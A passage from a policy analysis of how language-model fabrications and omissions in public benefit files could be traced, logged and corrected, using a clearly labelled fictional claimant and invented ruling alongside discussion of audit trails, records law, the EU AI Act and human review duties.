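The Dutch affair and Robodebt both show how a false statement can become more convincing as officials repeat it. In early 2016 Wiebes began to suspect that Toeslagen was unfairly treating parents at another childcare provider, De Parel. He asked for a briefing, and his staff described so much wrongdoing by the parents that he stopped worrying. According to slides he probably saw, 87% of the parents had no right to benefit. But Toeslagen had used the strict reading at De Parel, so the 87% would have included people in Bakker's position. An official who reads about Joan Pettifer's café job on four pages of a bundle could be similarly misled.

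In both affairs, the people affected also had to disprove the government's conclusions. People caught up in Robodebt searched for old payslips, and Dutch parents for receipts. Pettifer's task could be harder, because the café doesn't exist and so no document can prove that she doesn't work there. Warnings from inside the government achieved little in either country. People who appealed sometimes won, but for years their victories did not change the rule for anyone else.

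There is still a good case that the comparison is misleading. Every statement in Bakker's file could have been true, including that she had not proved €600 of her payments. Checking the file against its sources would not have helped her, because the problem was a harsh policy. Both governments were also counting on the money they expected to recover, and admitting the error would have meant abandoning a policy and refunding large numbers of people. A department gains nothing from the invented café and can delete it easily, so its officials have less reason to resist correcting it. Pettifer can also deny the job herself, whereas Bakker needed a lawyer to argue that the courts had misread the law.

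The remedies differ too. A single ruling in October 2019 undermined the strict reading for every parent, just as a ruling against income averaging could have helped everyone with a Robodebt debt. Fabrications have no common formula for a court to strike down. If a department decides 100,000 claims a year and one decision in 200 depends on an invented fact, 500 people will each have a different false statement in their file. If 50 of them appeal and win, the other 450 are no better off, even if the department obeys every ruling promptly.

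These differences make both affairs a poor guide to how fabrications arise or how common they are, but the affairs are still useful evidence of how a department behaves once somebody has found an error. Correcting Pettifer's note is cheap only if the department treats it as an isolated mistake. If it accepts that the same tool may have invented facts in thousands of other files, it faces an expensive search and perhaps a large compensation bill. Dutch officials had a similar choice after the ombudsman's report in 2017. They told ministers that CAF 11 was an isolated case and that they had already fixed the problem, and two state secretaries believed them.

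Fabrications could also be harder to expose than the Dutch policy was, because they are irregular. The CAF 11 parents used the same childminding agency, lost their benefit at the same time and had a lawyer who could see that their cases were alike. The government still took five years to admit that it had wrongly treated them as fraudsters. People with invented facts in their files may have nothing in common except the software that wrote their notes, and they are unlikely to learn about the software from a refusal letter.

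## What an audit trail has to keep

A department that finds an invented fact in one file needs to know where it came from and which other files may contain inventions from the same tool. An audit trail can help with both by keeping a dated, hard-to-alter record of what an official asked a language model, what the model returned, what people changed and who approved the result. No official is reported to have produced such a record in the court cases about invented precedents.

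### One sentence traced to its origin

Suppose the letter refusing Joan Pettifer's disability payment cites a case that does not exist: "In Marlowe v Director of Benefits (2019), the tribunal held that help in a relative's shop shows a capacity for work." A useful log would contain an entry like the following, which is entirely fictional.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and claim | 4417, Pettifer disability claim |
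| Time | 3 June, 10:42 |
| User | M. Oduya, adviser |
| Prompt | "Find tribunal rulings that helping in a family business shows capacity for work" |
| Documents supplied | Case summary, version 2; search of tribunal rulings (no results) |
| Model and version | Exact name and release; department's standing instructions, version 7 |
| Raw output | "In Marlowe v Director of Benefits (2019), the tribunal held that unpaid help in a relative's shop may show a capacity for work." |
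| Human edits | 10:51, Oduya deleted "unpaid" and changed "may show" to "shows" |
| Source checked | None opened |
| Approved by | R. Castell, senior official, 5 June, 16:20 |
| Used in | Advice, paragraph 9; refusal letter, paragraph 14 |

A reviewer would start with paragraph 14 of the letter and look up the entry behind it. The raw output contains the invented case name, so it came from the model, not Oduya. But Oduya made the error more damaging by changing a cautious statement about unpaid help into a firm one about any help. The reviewer would need both versions of the sentence to divide the blame between Oduya and the model.

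The prompt also shows that Oduya asked only for rulings that would support a refusal. The search of real rulings had found nothing, so the model had no real case to base its answer on when it named one. A department could program its software to stop when a search finds nothing, or at least to warn the adviser.

The log has to store the raw output. An investigator can't reliably recreate it by typing the same prompt, because models often give different answers to the same question and the vendor may have withdrawn that version of the model. The source field should name the document the official opened and the passage they relied on, because a busy adviser could tick a box without checking the source.

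The entry also leads back to the café. Oduya gave version 2 of the case summary to the model, and that version has its own entry, which lists the interview note as its source. The note's entry points to the telephone recording and the minute when the line crackled. If the department kept the recording, the reviewer can trace the false sentence through three officials' documents in a few minutes.

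### How the log resists alteration

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) proposed a general design for audit trails and built a small working version. The design has three layers, called capture, store and use.

In the capture layer, small programs attached to an organisation's existing tools write an entry, called an event, whenever something relevant happens. Many events are technical, such as the end of a training run, the release of a new version, a change to the standing instructions, or a request and its answer. People enter other events themselves. An approval records who allowed a model into service, for what purpose and why. A waiver records an exception to the usual controls and how long it lasts. An attestation is a formal statement such as "testing is complete". All events share core fields, including the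 time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, the data and the place where the model is used.

The store layer lets software add entries but not change old ones. Each entry carries a hash, a short string of characters that a public formula computes from the entry's content. Changing a single letter of the content produces a completely different hash. The calculation also includes the hash of the entry before:

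hash of entry 4417 = SHA-256 (content of entry 4417 + hash of entry 4416)

If Oduya changes "none opened" to "ruling opened" in the log a month later, the stored hash will no longer match the entry. If he recalculates the hash, it will no longer fit entry 4418, and he will have to redo that entry and every one after it. Someone who controls the entire log could do this. They could also delete the most recent entries, which would leave a shorter chain with no visible break. A department therefore needs to lodge its latest hash regularly with someone outside the department. For stronger protection, Ojewale and colleagues suggest external timestamping services and digital signatures.

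In the use layer, an auditor recomputes the hashes to check that the chain is intact, then filters the events by model, date or deployment. She can see which version was live on 3 June, who had approved it and what changed afterwards. The system can also log her access to the evidence.

This view would help most in finding other damaged files. If a department decides 100,000 claims a year and a faulty version was live for two weeks, the log would narrow the search to about 3,800 claims. The child protection department in Victoria instead had to look for documents that sounded like ChatGPT.

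However, the working version would not be enough to trace the Marlowe sentence. It stores hashes of each request and answer, with an optional short preview that it can blank out. A hash can prove that a surviving copy of the answer is genuine, but nobody can recover the answer from the hash. This is a sensible default for a bank with a busy customer chatbot, and the design allows links to fuller logs elsewhere. A public authority would have to make sure those logs still existed when someone appealed. The researchers illustrated the design with two invented scenarios, at a bank and a health service, and have not yet shown how it performs in a working office.

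### Recording what the system left out

If the summary of Pettifer's file omits the physiotherapist's finding, there is no false sentence to trace. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) proposes a record of "negative provenance" for such omissions. For each important output, the system would list the material the model received, the material the search found but ranked too low to include, and the passages it cut for length. Each exclusion would have a standard reason code, such as "duplicate", "too old" or "length limit".

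For Pettifer, the list might read: "Physiotherapist's report, pages 3 to 5, cut, length limit." A caseworker who saw that line would know to open the report. An auditor could also compare lists across many claims and find faults that no single claimant could see. For example, the system might have cut physiotherapists' reports in a third of disability cases, perhaps because they tend to come last in the scanned bundle.

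Niu argues that authorities could do this without seeing inside a vendor's model. That is true of the search and assembly steps, but the proposal can't explain an omission by the model itself. If the model received the whole report and ignored page 4, the list would show only that page 4 went in. The list would also miss a report that a clerk never scanned. Someone would still have to compare the summary with the full file to find either omission.

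### Gaps between the log and the decision

An official can read a chatbot's answer on her own phone and type it into a case note. The department's log will then accurately record that she typed the text, but misleadingly omit that it came from a chatbot. The same thing happens if she retypes an answer from an approved tool, because the software can track text only when it is pasted.

Logs can also miss conversations. At West Midlands Police, a log of the Copilot searches could have shown which claims about Amsterdam came from AI, but not what the Dutch commanders had said in a meeting nobody recorded. Software also cannot record whether Castell, who approved Pettifer's refusal, thought about paragraph 14 before signing, but it can record that she had the letter open for 40 seconds, and an investigator could draw some conclusions from that.

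When an outside consultant writes a report, as Deloitte did in Australia and Canada, the authority may receive the finished report but not the prompts. The authority can require the prompts in its contract, but it has to do so before the work begins.

The source field is therefore probably the most useful. If officials had to link every citation and important fact to a document they had opened, the rule would apply equally to text from an approved tool, a private phone or a colleague. Oduya could not have honestly completed that field for Marlowe, however he had found it.

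### Whether prompts and drafts are public records

Public-records laws already cover some of this material, but they differ over what officials must keep and for how long.

In Britain, freedom of information law covers information that staff generate with AI for work, as well as their prompts, according to the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. If a tool saves past conversations, an authority must search it when a request covers them. The authority can't refuse a request on the grounds that the output is inaccurate, though it should explain its doubts. A journalist has already obtained a minister's ChatGPT prompts through a freedom of information request, as johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts* recounts. The law also covers official business on private accounts, although an authority may struggle to find those records.

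A right to request information is of little use once the information has been deleted. The regulator, the ICO, advises authorities to move official AI material into a proper records system with suitable retention periods. According to its own privacy notice, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the ICO deletes all Copilot prompts and responses after seven days, though staff may first copy anything important into a case file. If Pettifer's department followed the same schedule and nobody made a copy, the Marlowe prompt might be deleted before she had opened her letter.

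Australia's federal rules are more specific about decisions. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* classes any AI content that an agency creates or receives as a Commonwealth record. Agencies may destroy minor drafts and routine meeting transcripts, but must keep output they rely on to support a decision. If they accept AI text without review, they should label it as AI-generated and unconfirmed, which would have kept a warning attached to the café note.

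The advice on prompts is less firm. The National Archives of Australia says agencies will generally not need to keep them, but should consider doing so for important or risky matters. If an agency needs the prompts as evidence and can't save them, it should reconsider using AI for the task. The state of New South Wales asks for more as standard. The NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping* includes the software and the prompts, inputs or algorithms behind an AI-generated record among the details to save with it.

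American federal agencies have much more freedom. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record under *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memo the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) issued in August 2026. A prompt probably becomes a record if the agency saves it in its own system and staff circulate it or use it for official purposes. A chat that remains on a company's platform may not count. A log that a user switches on only to help her own memory is likely to be a personal file.

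NARA allows agencies to destroy an "intermediary" record, one they used to create another record, once the later record exists. If the raw output counts as intermediary, an American adviser in Oduya's position could delete it as soon as the advice was finished. The memo also requires agencies' policies to protect the legal rights of the people affected, so a cautious agency has good reason to keep the output longer. Local rules can be stricter. In King County, Washington, prompts and results that relate to county business are public records, and staff must keep them for a period that depends on their content and function.

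The Dutch Open Government Act covers recorded information, in any format, that an authority makes or receives and relates to its public task. In 2019 the Raad van State held that the previous law covered work messages on officials' private phones. A saved prompt about a benefit claim appears to fit the current Act's definition. How long an authority must keep the prompt depends on the retention schedules it adopts under archives law.

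### What the EU AI Act covers, and when

The logging rules in the European Union's AI Act apply only to systems it classes as high risk. These include systems for specified uses in eight areas, among them policing, asylum, the courts and essential public services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover any system that an authority intends to use to assess a person's eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim a payment. The risk model that picked out Dutch parents for checks would very probably count as high risk today.

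A system stays on the list even if a person makes the final decision. But the Act exempts a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or that improves work a person has already completed, as long as it does not profile people. The company that supplies the system assesses for itself whether the system qualifies. The Commission's draft examples show which systems used for benefits it would exempt.

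| What the tool does for the official | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether to pay a claim | High risk |
| Flags a claim for a person to investigate | High risk |
| Answers legal questions about the particular claim | High risk |
| Points to general legal provisions and guidance | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports | Exempt, if the official must review the relevant information in the reports |
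| Transcribes and summarises an interview | Exempt, if the official was present and can check the summary |
| Translates an application | Exempt |

Pettifer's interview tool would therefore be exempt, because her caseworker was on the call and could have corrected the note. The tool that summarised her medical evidence would also be exempt, although an error in either could cost her the payment. The Commission reasons that such output only supports the decision. That holds if officials check the output, but the experiments on human checking give limited reason to expect that they will.

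Drafting tools are harder to classify. Software that tidies an official's finished reasons should be exempt because it improves completed work. A model that expands "refuse, can work part-time" into two pages of reasons is different, because it adds reasoning that did not exist before. The benefits examples do not include such a tool. A supplier might argue that the official had already decided, while a claimant could reply that a decision without reasons is unfinished.

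The European Commission's draft guidelines treat several tools as a single system if they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision. A part that would be exempt alone then loses its exemption. A department that bought one product to transcribe, summarise and recommend could not avoid the rules by describing the summary as preparation. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

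High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their working lives. Suppliers and the authorities using the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act lists what the log must contain, including who verified the result. For benefits systems, it sets only general purposes for logging, such as detecting risks and monitoring how the system operates. An authority could probably comply without saving the wording of a prompt or an official's edits.

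Six months is also short for this purpose. The invented cases in Susan Neill-Fraser's parole papers took longer than that to come to light, as did many of the false Robodebt debts. A department that wants its log to be useful in a dispute should keep the entries for as long as someone can challenge the decision.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for the eight listed areas now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, according to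 datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

### Objections to keeping everything

The objection that an audit trail would be too large is weak as far as storage goes. Suppose each of 100,000 claims a year involves ten requests to a model, and each request and its documents take up 100 kilobytes of text. That comes to about 100 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Recordings take more space but are still cheap to store. The difficulty is that the log would gain a million entries a year, more than anyone could read.

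Privacy is a more serious concern. The prompts would contain Pettifer's medical history and details about her brother, who never applied for anything. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal content as possible and storing metadata, such as times and version numbers, in preference to raw text. This is good advice for a chatbot that answers general questions, but following it for a decision about a named person removes the evidence that person would need. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text in Pettifer's case file, under the access rules that already protect her medical reports, and put only metadata in the central log.

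If Pettifer gets the café deleted from her record, the log must still contain it so that someone can investigate the error. The department has to mark that log entry as false and keep it away from any tool that searches the file, or the next summary may include the café again.

Logging could also push officials towards AI tools that aren't logged. An adviser who expects her manager to read her prompts may use her own phone instead, and some asylum decision-makers already use unofficial tools. There seems to be no good evidence on how large this effect would be, and Ojewale and colleagues call for field experiments on whether audit trails change behaviour. A department could reduce the temptation by giving staff an approved tool that works well and by promising not to use the log to measure their productivity. It would have to keep that promise, because staff would probably stop trusting it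 after a single disciplinary case over a clumsy prompt.

The objection that nobody will read the logs has the most support from experience. The Home Office stopped testing its asylum search tool, although it logs the questions staff ask. Niu gives a broader reason for concern. In data on ten countries from 2016 to 2024, the more digitised a country's public services were, the less likely a public database was to record any AI incident there that year. This might mean that digital governments make fewer mistakes or that they are better at handling them without publicity. The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, and Niu accepts that the data can't separate the two explanations.

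A simple software query could list every decision letter that cites a case whose source no official opened. Entry 4417 would have appeared on that list before Castell signed. Reviewers would then need to examine only the listed letters and a random sample of the rest. But somebody must have the job of running the query and the authority to stop a letter.

### What a complete entry cannot establish

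Every field in entry 4417 could be accurate even though the Marlowe case does not exist. The log records that a model produced the sentence at 10:42, but someone has to search the law reports to learn whether the sentence is true. Ojewale and colleagues similarly point out that a trail can show that one event followed another, but not that the first caused the second. Castell might have refused Pettifer even without paragraph 14.

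A good trail can also support a false statement. If Pettifer's doctor had confused her with another patient, the log would link the summary to a genuine letter that an official had opened and read, and every check would pass. An adviser may also correctly cite a well-known ruling from memory and leave the source field empty, so an empty field is a reason to look further but doesn't prove an error.

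The log is more useful in the café example because an interview note usually has no outside source to consult. It would point a reviewer to the right minute of the recording, though she would still have to listen to it.

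## Duties to check AI output

The log entry for the invented Marlowe ruling shows that M. Oduya, the fictional adviser who used it, never opened a source. R. Castell signed the refusal letter two days later. Whether either broke a rule depends on where they work, and most of the rules are too vague to settle the question.

### What officials have to check

In Britain, Oduya probably did break a duty to check AI output. The UK Government's (2025) AI Playbook for departments and other public bodies states that anyone who uses AI output should take responsibility for it and check that it is accurate. A shorter government version of the principles is firmer about AI outputs: "you must verify them".

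Castell's position is less clear. The Playbook requires people to validate AI-influenced decisions in high-risk areas, such as healthcare, policing and justice. Losing a disability payment is serious for Joan Pettifer, but the department would have to judge whether the decision counts as high-risk. Guidance from 2024 was broader and, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, called for a trained and qualified person to validate all decisions that AI output feeds into.

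The Playbook's most useful advice for someone like Pettifer is that officials should treat AI output about a person as a "statistically informed guess", not fact. A caseworker who followed this advice would have replayed the recording before relying on the café job. But the next official saw the job in a colleague's summary, where it looked like a fact.

Australia's rules focus more on AI tools than on the individual sentences they produce. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) has applied to most federal departments since December 2025. Departments must assess new uses of AI, keep a register of the important ones and name someone accountable for each. According to the agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, high-risk uses need a review at least once a year, and departments have until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing tools.

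The Digital Transformation Agency's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* gives briefer instructions to staff. They must check output for accuracy, fairness and bias, remain accountable for what they use, and not let AI make final decisions. The instructions also cover contractors and consultants, but only when they use public tools such as ChatGPT.

The main policy does not cover incidental use of AI unless it meets one of several tests, such as materially influencing a decision. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* gives internet searches with AI features as an example of incidental use. An Australian official looking up an old football fixture, as the West Midlands intelligence manager did, might well have considered the search incidental.

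Australia is clearer than Britain about the possible consequences of not checking AI output. In advice on automated decisions, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) warns that a minister who relies on AI output "without proper validation" may not have fulfilled a legal duty to decide. It also lists an official's failure to validate output as a possible problem under the statutory duty of care and diligence. But it does not define proper validation, so Oduya could still dispute what he should have done.

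The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, sets the American federal rules. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) reserved the strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or other significant effect (Mondaq, *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*). Agencies must train staff to oversee such systems and, unless they obtain a waiver, must stop or pause any that do not meet the minimum requirements (Hunton, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*).

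*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them, or 12%, as high-impact. Oduya took the ruling almost word for word from the model in his research tool. An American agency could still make the self-serving argument that the tool was not high-impact, because the principal basis for refusing Pettifer was Oduya's advice and not the model's answer.

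Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the public agency using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A caseworker with an impossible daily target arguably lacks that support, so the standard is demanding if regulators take it seriously.

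Neither article requires anyone to compare each output with its source. The Act comes closest for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt some police, border and asylum work.

The draft exemption for tools that summarise medical reports relies on the official's review of those reports as a safeguard. But once a tool is exempt, Article 26 of the Act no longer guarantees that the official has the training or support to review them.

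| | Britain | Australia | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must check | Anyone who uses the output; a person must validate high-risk decisions | Anyone who uses the output | Trained staff, for high-impact AI | People the authority assigns, for high-risk systems |
| What they check | Accuracy, discrimination and harm | Accuracy, fairness and bias | How the system works in use | How the system works in use |
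| Against which source | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Record of the check | Departments document the review stages, not each check | Departments should consider recording officials' reasoning | Agencies document compliance, not each check | Required only for remote biometric identification |
| If nobody checks | The guidance carries no penalty of its own | Possible breach of the duty of care and diligence | The agency may have to stop using the system | Possible fines, if national law allows them against public bodies |

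Like the Act's logging rules, the European duties do not apply until December 2027.

Under any of these rules, Oduya could reread his paragraph, find nothing odd and honestly report that he had checked it. That would be harder if he had to fill in the log's source field. The Bombay High Court set much the same test for the tax office's three missing judgments.

### The arithmetic of checking

A department can estimate how many errors will get past its staff with a simple formula:

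errors left = cases × error rate × share of errors missed

Suppose a tool writes 10,000 summaries, 9% of them are flawed, and staff catch 80% of the flawed ones. Staff would then miss 180 flawed summaries (10,000 × 0.09 × 0.20).

The 9% comes from the Home Office's early pilot and includes omissions as well as fabrications. At the 15% failure rate that specialists later found in general use, 300 flawed summaries would get through. The 80% is illustrative and close to the rate Beck's online workers achieved on the errors that were easiest to spot.

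Checking also uses some of the time the tool saves. The pilot's average saving of 23 minutes a case would come to about 3,830 hours over 10,000 cases. The table shows how many of those hours would remain if staff spent longer checking. Its checking times and detection rates are assumptions.

| Extra checking per summary | Flawed summaries caught | Flawed summaries left | Staff hours still saved |
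|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 720 | 3,830 |
| 5 minutes | 50% | 450 | 3,000 |
| 10 minutes | 80% | 180 | 2,170 |
| 20 minutes | 95% | 45 | 500 |
| 30 minutes | 99% | 9 | −1,170 |

Extending each check from five minutes to ten would take about three hours of staff time for each additional flawed summary caught. Extending it from ten to twenty would take about twelve hours. If one flawed summary in ten would have led to a wrong decision, the second extension would take about 120 hours for each wrong decision prevented. That might still be worthwhile for asylum decisions, where a wrong refusal can send someone back to danger, but it would be hard to justify for parking permits.

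A department could reasonably choose the twenty-minute check and still save a little time, but it could not then promise ministers a saving of the full 23 minutes. Both figures need to be in the same business case, because otherwise managers may set targets as if checking took no time.

Replacing a poor tool may do more good than telling staff to be careful. If 1% of 10,000 summaries were flawed and nobody checked them, 100 flawed summaries would get through, compared with the 180 that get past fairly careful staff when 9% are flawed. But errors take longer to find as they become rarer. If each summary takes ten minutes to check, staff spend about 2.3 hours for each flawed summary they catch at a 9% error rate, and about 21 hours at 1%. Managers will therefore be tempted to cut the checks as tools improve. That could be sensible, provided the department has measured the 1% rate on its own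 cases and measures it again after every update.

### The official or the authority

A traditional view is that whoever signs a document is responsible for every word in it. Castell had the power to refuse Pettifer's claim, and also to send the letter back and ask to see the Marlowe ruling. If relying on software were an excuse, she would have less reason to read what she signs. Courts already hold lawyers who file invented cases to a similar standard. The rule is also easy for the public to understand, since a claimant can see who signed the letter but not who decided to buy the software.

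The weakness of this view is that one person can check only so much. Suppose Castell signs 20 letters a day, each containing 30 statements of fact. Spending 30 seconds on each statement would take her five hours a day. She could not check some statements at all. She was not on the telephone when the line crackled, and if the department has deleted the recording, she could not discover that the café was invented, however careful she was. Disciplining her for missing it would not help the next person in her job detect a similar fabrication.

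The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system, despite having had little control over it. In Pettifer's case, the department bought the tool, set the daily targets and decided how long to keep recordings, so on this view the department should answer for the result.

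Authorities do not always seem to make those choices carefully. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 language models for the German public sector. They report that, in their experience, public bodies seldom choose a model by systematic evaluation and are often influenced by press coverage of new models or a preference for models from a particular country. No model in the test was best at everything, and size was a poor guide to quality. Caseworkers have no control over which model their authority chooses or how good it is.

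Caputo proposes a legal framework for judging authorities on such choices. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Judges would give weight to whether the agency had audited the system against set standards. An update that in effect changed the rule the system applies would require a new public process. Because one evaluation can serve many decisions, the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

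This would suit errors that recur across many files, such as a tendency to drop physiotherapists' reports. It would help less for someone whose file contains a one-off fabrication. An audit may correctly find that 99% of summaries are sound, but Pettifer's may be among the other 1%. A judge who deferred to the audit without looking at her file could leave the invented café in it.

Making the authority responsible may also lead everyone inside it to assume that someone else is checking. At West Midlands Police, nobody looked up the false match before it went into the final report. An adviser who never opens a source has little to fear if only the department has to answer for errors.

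The UK Government's Playbook tells individual users to take responsibility for outputs but adds that ultimate responsibility "always rests with the public organisation". This is defensible, because checking a fact, facing discipline and repairing the harm are separate responsibilities. The department should always have to correct Pettifer's file and pay what it owes her, whoever made the mistake. Whether it should also discipline an official depends on what that person could have done. Oduya could have searched for Marlowe in two minutes and did not, so he has little excuse. Nobody could have expected Castell to find the café without a recording, so the fault in that case lies with whoever designed the process.

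### Whether human review justifies the tool

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of these algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect. He argues that the promise of oversight then makes a faulty tool look acceptable and gives agencies and vendors a way to avoid blame. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve it.

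Green wrote mainly about algorithms that predict or recommend, before officials widely used chatbots, but the objection applies at least as well to invented facts. Current rules let a department list "a human reviews the output" as a safeguard without measuring how many errors the human catches. The arithmetic above requires that number, which is still missing for serving officials who check AI summaries.

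The best argument for using AI despite its errors is that unaided officials make mistakes too, as the Home Office's many substandard asylum decisions show. If officials made fewer mistakes when reviewing AI output than when working alone, refusing to use the tool would harm claimants. But that improvement has to be shown with evidence, and the benefits can be small. The model in the Colorado unemployment trial saved officials four seconds per case. For so small a benefit, even a low risk of fabricated information about a claimant is hard to accept.

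Green's test need not rule out every tool. An agency could pass it by planting errors in a few hundred drafts, counting how many its own staff catch, and publishing the result. This would take weeks.

A more moderate position is to use AI only where checking the output is much quicker than producing it by hand. Finding the relevant clause in 300 pages of benefits law may take an hour, while reading the clause a model points to takes a minute. An AI-written interview note also meets this standard if the caseworker who held the interview reads it the same afternoon. A summary of a long file does not, because the caseworker would have to read the file to find out what the summary left out. Drafted reasons that describe how an official weighed the evidence also fail if nobody had weighed it before the model wrote them.

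Restricting AI to output that is easy to check would exclude some of the tasks where it saves the most time, and departments short of staff would resist the rule. People also skip checks that are quick. Anyone at West Midlands Police could have looked up West Ham's fixtures in a minute. The rule would make a duty to verify realistic, but somebody would still have to enforce that duty.

### Designs that make checking cheaper

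Four changes to tools and office routines could reduce the cost of checking. They catch different errors.

| Design | Invented ruling or study | Invented fact about a person | Misread source | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to source passages | Yes, if the official opens the link | Yes, if the link leads to the original evidence | Usually | No |
| Automatic citation look-up | Yes | No | Misquotations only | No |
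| A second person checks a sample | In sampled cases | In sampled cases, if the original survives | In sampled cases | In sampled cases, if she reads the whole file |
| Ban on AI-supplied authorities | Yes, if staff obey it | No | Sometimes | No |

Links to source passages would probably help the most people, because they work for ordinary facts as well as legal citations. If a summary contains 12 factual statements and each link takes 20 seconds to follow, the official needs four minutes to check them, well under the 23 minutes the tool is supposed to save. But the links have to lead to the original source. In Pettifer's case, an official who followed a link from the summary to the interview note would find the café sentence there, which would seem to confirm it. Only a link to the recording would reveal the error.

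The Digital Transformation Agency recommends other features to discourage over-reliance, including reminders that AI can fabricate, accuracy scores, and alerts when a user has accepted a risky decision. It also suggests offering a choice of answers instead of one. Reminders have not worked well in experiments, and a high accuracy score may stop people from checking the output. A choice of answers might make an official think harder, but every answer could contain the same fabrication.

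Automatic look-up is the cheapest of the four checks. Software can compare every citation in a letter with a database of judgments before anyone signs it, and would have flagged Marlowe immediately. If it also compared quotations with the full text, it could have caught the invented paragraphs that an Indian tribunal attributed to real judgments. It would still not catch an adviser misstating what a real ruling means. It would also flag genuine rulings missing from the database, such as the unpublished tribunal decisions in the Robodebt affair, so a person would need to review the warnings.

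A second person who checks a small sample of summaries will miss most of the flawed ones, so the main purpose of the check is to estimate how common they are. If 180 flawed summaries out of 10,000 have got past the first reader, a colleague who checks 5% of the 10,000 will see about nine of them. Nine flawed summaries in a sample of 500 would suggest a true rate of somewhere between 0.8% and 3.4%, which is rough but much better than a count of complaints. She should read the original evidence before the summary, because otherwise the summary may mislead her as it did the first reader.

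Having two people check every case catches more errors but costs much more. If each person independently caught 80% of the flawed summaries, 36 flawed ones in every 10,000 summaries would get past both. In practice, both people would tend to miss the same plausible fabrications, so the number would lie between 36 and the 180 that would get past one checker. A department could reserve double checks for its most serious decisions, such as returning someone to prison or removing a child.

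Under a ban on AI-supplied authorities, officials may cite only rulings, studies and guidelines they found in a recognised database. The strict version gives up a useful aid, since models are good at suggesting where to look. A milder version would let staff follow up a model's suggestion but cite a source only after opening it. Both versions rely partly on honesty, because an adviser could still copy a citation from a chatbot on his phone. Automatic look-up would flag the citation if the case did not exist. The search of real rulings for Pettifer's claim found nothing, so under either version Oduya would have had to write that he knew of no ruling to support the refusal.

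## Notice, reasons and appeal

Joan Pettifer knows that her brother has no café, but no official can tell this from her file. If the department has deleted the recording, she is therefore the person best placed to correct the error. She can do it in one sentence if the department shows her the claim, gives her time to answer, and lets her reach someone who can change both the record and the decision.

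It would also help her to know that software wrote the interview note, but it matters more that the refusal letter spells out the claims it relies on. She needs to know what a claim is to deny it, and she can do that even if the letter never mentions AI. Disclosing the use of AI is more useful when something has been left out, because it gives her a reason to ask for the summary, where she can notice that the physiotherapist's finding is missing.

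Winning an appeal may not correct the record. A tribunal could award Pettifer the payment because it believes her doctor, without deciding anything about the café. The note would then stay on file for whoever reviews her award in two years.

### What the Home Office tells asylum claimants

Illingworth points out that asylum claimants in Britain can correct the record of their interview but never see the AI summary of it. In April 2026 Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament that the department gives claimants no details of its processes or tools and that introducing AI had not changed this. His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that claimants "are not specifically told AI has been used".

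The Home Office's reason is that a person decides and the tool only assists. It says a summary is an additional aid and the caseworker must still review the full transcript. In October a spokesperson told the magazine *WIRED* that the tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

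This is a reasonable position if caseworkers do read everything. Officials have always made notes and relied on colleagues' summaries, and the law has not generally required them to hand over every working paper. A refused claimant also gets a letter with reasons. If the letter wrongly says that she denied ever being arrested, her lawyer can check the transcript.

The letter giving reasons arrives after the decision, and it will not mention evidence that the caseworker never read. If an AI summary left out a claimant's arrest, every sentence in her letter may still be true. She could guess that something went wrong because the letter doesn't mention the arrest, but she could not tell whether the caseworker had disbelieved her account of it or had never seen it.

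### The legal opinion against the tools

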